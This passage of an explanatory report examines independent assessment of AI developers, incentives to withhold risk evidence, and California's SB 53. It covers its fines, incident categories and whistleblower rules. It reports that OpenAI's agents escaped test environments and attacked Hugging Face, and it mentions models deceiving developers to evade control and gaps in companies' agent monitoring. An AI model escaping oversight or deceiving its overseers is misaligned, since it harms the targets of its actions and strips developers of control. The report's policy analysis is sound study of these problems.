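The effect on candour depends more on what the remaining employees believe about the dismissals than on who is right about them. Suppose an evaluator interviews 15 people, three of whom know about a serious problem. If each of the three has a 50% chance of mentioning it, the evaluator has an 87.5% chance of hearing about it. If the dismissals reduce each person's chance to 20%, the evaluator's chance falls to about 49%. The evaluator would notice nothing unusual, because a cautious employee gives the same answers as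 one who knows of no problem.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so the work continued, but the access it granted was limited. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would let staff know what they could safely say, and would give a company that dismissed someone for a real breach a rule to cite.

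### Scoring a developer that withholds evidence

Anyone who rates AI developers by risk has to decide how to treat missing evidence. If raters fill the gap with their best guess, a company may get a better rating by hiding bad results, but if they penalize secrecy, the rating becomes a poor estimate of the risk.

Suppose a rating body publishes a figure for each developer's risk of causing a serious incident. The risks are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and each developer knows its own and wants a low rating. Half of the developers can't publish their evidence, for honest reasons such as security that are unrelated to how dangerous their models are. The other half can choose whether to publish. The body gives every silent developer the same figure, *g*, so a developer that can choose will stay silent if its risk is above *g*.

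The silent group then consists of all the developers that can't publish, whose average risk is 5%, and the secretive ones, whose average is halfway between *g* and 10%. The best guess is the figure that equals the average risk of the whole group. Solving for it gives

*g* = 20 − √200 ≈ 5.9%.

| Rating for silence | Share hiding evidence, among those that could publish | True average risk of silent developers |
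|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 5.8% |
| 5.9% | 41% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 20% | 5.7% |
| 10% | None | 5.0% |

If the body rates silent developers at 5.9%, the rating is correct on average, but a developer with a 9% risk improves its rating by more than three points by saying nothing. A higher rating discourages hiding more effectively but is less accurate. A rating of 10% removes the incentive to hide, so every developer that can publish does, and the body rates the rest, who have honest reasons for silence, at twice their true average risk.

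The rating body could publish an honest estimate of the risk and a separate grade for openness. A regulator could then penalize a low grade, for example by making secretive developers wait longer for approval. This keeps the risk estimate accurate, but it discourages secrecy only if the penalty for a low grade outweighs the benefit of a better risk rating. If customers look only at the risk estimate, a developer with bad results will still prefer to hide them.

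The body could instead publish a range, which for a silent developer would be 0% to 10%. That would be honest but nearly useless for making decisions.

Confidential access addresses the cause of the problem by leaving fewer developers with an honest reason for silence. If nine-tenths of the developers that can't publish their evidence were able to show it confidentially to an assessor, the best guess for those that still refused would rise to about 8.2%. Only the most dangerous developers would then benefit from hiding their evidence. METR's November assessment of Anthropic worked roughly this way, with METR seeing the evidence and the public seeing the verdict. The public then has to trust the assessor, so it matters who chooses and pays them.

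### Pooled funding and common standards

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and an independent body would use it to hire assessors, so a developer could not reward a lenient assessor or stop paying a strict one. The Gujarat reform paired such a fund with random assignment and other changes.

Pooled funding would solve only part of the problem at the leading AI companies. The best-known assessors already refuse the companies' money but still need their permission to see anything. A fund would have to come with a right of access, which voluntary agreements don't provide. Random assignment also requires several qualified assessors to choose from. METR appears in all three of the arrangements compared above, which suggests that there are few for now.

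Donations are the main alternative to company money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This protects it from pressure by any one developer, but donors to such a group probably already think AI is dangerous, and alarming findings may help it raise more. A compulsory levy on developers would avoid dependence on either donors or developers' willingness to pay, although the body that spent the money could have its own political leanings.

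Common standards would make it easier to see how independent an assessment was. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. A useful standard would require assessors to list the requests a company refused, state who could edit the text, and say whether anyone had withdrawn. These disclosures wouldn't force a company to be open, but they would let readers compare assessments without relying on each assessor to volunteer its compromises.

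Embedded assessors have already produced findings that would be hard to get from outside. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, that revealed previously unknown weaknesses in how the companies monitored their own AI agents. A colleague from Redwood Research took part in the OpenAI exercise. Transluce hopes its pilot will lead to a larger programme, and METR thinks periodic outside assessment of companies' internal use of AI should become standard across the industry.

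Working so closely with a company can also make an assessor more sympathetic to it, especially one who might want a job there. OpenAI's published protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners leaves out that examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, so a bank can't end their access because it dislikes their findings.

### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

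Anthropic's risk reports give little support to the claim that developers inflate risk to sell products or shape regulation. The company has rated catastrophic risks "very low" or "low". When METR disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning, it generally found the company too reassuring, as with detecting hidden intentions in 2025 and the factor of two in 2026. Anthropic could have emphasized the estimate of 1.97 if it had wanted to frighten people.

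A subtler version of the charge is that developers exaggerate what their models can do while playing down the risk, since both help sales. The claim that AI is speeding up AI research is a good test because it both impresses investors and alarms regulators. Anthropic's staff polls gave a figure of 12, but in August the company publicly claimed less than two. METR then estimated about two. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so its estimate probably didn't just reflect its expectations.

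This is one claim by one company, and METR relied on that company's data. The redactions don't show whether the claim is accurate, because a company that had exaggerated or understated the danger would want to hide the evidence, and an honest one might cut the same pages to protect its trade secrets.

Outsiders can check a warning more directly by testing the model itself. In May, METR tested the preview version of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose restricted release Altman had called marketing. The model already performed close to the level experts expected of the best models by the end of the year. This result supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. It gives weaker support to the company's warning about cyberattacks, because METR measured software work in general.

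METR's later review of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. This approach is a reasonable way to catch a large exaggeration, but a developer could probably still mislead an assessor slightly by carefully selecting or framing its results.

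An accurate warning can also serve the company that gives it. According to Brinsa, Dario Amodei urged AI companies in September to slow down, arguing that their models were doing more and more of the work of developing their successors. A general slowdown would reduce Anthropic's sales, but it might also make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. METR's findings support Amodei's claim about the models, and a regulator can act on that claim without deciding why he made it. The regulator can separately determine whether a particular rule would favour Anthropic by looking at who would bear its costs.

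## Laws against false statements about AI risk

The agreements that let outside evaluators into AI companies are voluntary, and a developer that misleads the public may lose little besides its reputation. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which made some false statements about AI risk illegal when it took effect in January 2026.

### What developers must publish and report

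SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

California SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. AGORA's copy of the law lists three kinds of incident that count: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model evading its developer's or user's control.

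A large developer must:

- publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months
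- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The developer decides what its framework promises. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, described the requirement as "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" plus honesty about it. The law still gives outsiders a fixed text to compare with the company's conduct. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it cut and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later check that version to see whether the developer had redacted only what the law allows or had also removed embarrassing material.

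### The ban and the good-faith exception

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a company that invented a danger to advertise its model would also break the law.

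The word "misleading" probably covers some selective reporting. In the earlier example, the developer that ran a noisy test five times and published only a passing result said nothing false, but a court could easily find that it had misled readers.

The ban exempts statements that a developer made both in good faith and reasonably under the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed its model was safe but had ignored its own alarming test results would have trouble meeting the second condition. Without an exception like this, honest people would be afraid to give estimates.

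But it is hard to prove that an estimate of an unprecedented disaster is unreasonable. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. A developer could pick almost any figure in between and find respectable forecasters who agreed with it. The ban should therefore work better for factual claims, such as whether a test took place, than for probability estimates.

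### Enforcement so far

SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advised California on implementing it. The report's contributors disclosed that one of them had since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the Office of Emergency Services.

The federal government may override the law. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would replace state AI laws and give the federal government power to stop model releases.

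No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. An early test of the law came in February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model couldn't, but admitted having no definitive test.

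The good-faith exception covers only statements, not breaches of a framework, so OpenAI could not use it to excuse a breach, even if it had sincerely misread its own rules. A court would still have to decide what the rules meant, which gives every developer a reason to write vague rules, much as IPCC authors could protect a claim by making it harder to refute. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

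The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a larger gap. At a hearing in August, a state official said the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is far from clear whether the law required one. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

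OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. One executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the requirement could burden smaller rivals but might be necessary.

In November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on those claims yet.

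### Can a $1 million fine deter a lie?

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer can break the ban on false statements without risking this fine.

A fine deters a false statement only if

fine × chance of detection > gain from the statement.

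Suppose an honest risk report would delay a release by 30 days and cost the developer $50 million in profit. If the state has a 20% chance of detecting a lie and winning the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty for lying is $200,000. The developer would gain 250 times that amount by lying, and 50 times the fine even if detection were certain.

The fine could deter a lie only when telling the truth would delay the release very briefly. If releasing a month earlier is worth $50 million, each hour is worth about $69,000.

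| Chance of detection | Longest delay a $1 million fine would make worthwhile | With the original $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 hours | 29 hours |
| 50% | 7.2 hours | 3 days |
| 100% | 14.4 hours | 6 days |

The state could seek more by counting each false statement as a separate violation, but at a 20% chance of detection it would need to count 250 violations to cancel the gain.

California's older unfair competition law may deter false statements better than SB 53 does. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if a judge counted each misled customer as a separate violation, a company that misled 100,000 customers could face up to $250 million in penalties. Lost business and investor claims could also cost the company far more than the SB 53 fine.

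### Employees who speak up

A company's own employees are the people most likely to spot its false statements. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a *covered employee*, someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

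This part of the law protects covered employees who take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so an employee who told only METR about a problem would not be protected under it, even if METR was working inside the company at the time.

The rules on proof favor employees. Once an employee shows that reporting a problem probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. If the employee had reported to someone on the list, this could matter in disputes such as the one over OpenAI's dismissals, where the two sides gave different reasons.

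*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Legislators removed contractors, for example, although contractors may see much of the same evidence as staff. Employees outside safety roles can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

Better protection should raise the chance of detection, but the fine would still be too small to deter lying. If the chance rose from 20% to 50% in the example above, the gain from lying would still be 100 times the expected penalty.

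### New York and the European Union

The Institute for Law & AI points out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore fall into the same gap in those states. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and its fines reach $3 million for repeat violations. In the deterrence example, a $3 million fine that was sure to be imposed would outweigh the gain from avoiding a delay of less than two days.

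The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, demands more outside checking than SB 53, which lets a developer comply by truthfully stating that no outsider took part. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't want outside testing could easily use the shortage of qualified evaluators as an excuse.

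### The price of a warning

A developer that speaks frankly about danger gives its opponents evidence. In their complaint, California's lawyers note that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade" and argue that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. They also quote current and former employees on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, and disclose OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the same month, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits sued leading AI developers, citing warnings from the companies' own leaders.

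Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious accident. If one happens, it expects to pay $50 million in damages if a court thinks it couldn't have known of the danger, and $200 million if its published warning proves that it knew. Publishing the warning and changing nothing else raises its expected damages from $2.5 million to $10 million. The extra $7.5 million is far more than the maximum fine for one misleading omission, so the company's lawyers may well advise silence.

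A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* made a similar complaint about the ban itself, calling it "an incentive for AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk". SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But executives can still avoid the subject in interviews, and a developer worried about what its records might show can choose a framework that calls for fewer tests.

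California's complaint, though, is that OpenAI knew of the danger, promised precautions and failed to take them, not that it warned people. If the developer in the example followed its warning with precautions that cut the chance of an accident to 1%, its expected damages would fall to $2 million, less than if it had kept quiet and done nothing. The cost of the precautions might change that comparison, but a warning is most expensive for a company that doesn't act on it. Taking precautions gives less protection against people who want to halt the work altogether, because they can quote a careful developer's warning as easily as a careless one's.

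### Safe harbours and confidential reports

A *safe harbour* protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. American aviation has one. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could stop courts from treating a published risk estimate as proof that the developer knew of a danger. In the example, this would remove the $7.5 million cost of the warning.

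The people harmed in an accident might then lose their best evidence. A developer could also list every conceivable danger to gain protection, and readers wouldn't know which of a hundred warnings had worried its staff. A narrower rule would protect an estimate only if the developer had also recorded what it did in response, and the developer could still be sued over its conduct. That would encourage developers to write down bad news without excusing them for ignoring it.

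Confidential reporting lets a developer tell the government things it wouldn't tell competitors or people who might sue. SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' reports and the summaries of internal risks from California's public records law. Legislators originally planned to make the internal risk assessments public. The state can forward incident reports to legislators and the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish anonymised totals each year.

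Officials who receive reports of AI risks may neither act on them nor tell the public. SB 53 requires officials to review developers' incident reports but not developers' summaries of internal risks. Publishing anonymous totals may not help much when there are only a few large developers. If one company reported 20 incidents and four others reported none, the public would see only the total of 20 and might blame the whole industry. Officials could let an independent reviewer read the confidential reports and publish an opinion on whether the state had responded adequately.

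Protected staff disclosures can also stay inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report. This gives managers a chance to fix a problem quickly, but also time to prepare a defence before a regulator hears of it. Employees can instead go straight to the Attorney General, and those who doubt that managers will act have good reason to do so, because the law doesn't require the company to pass internal complaints on to the state.
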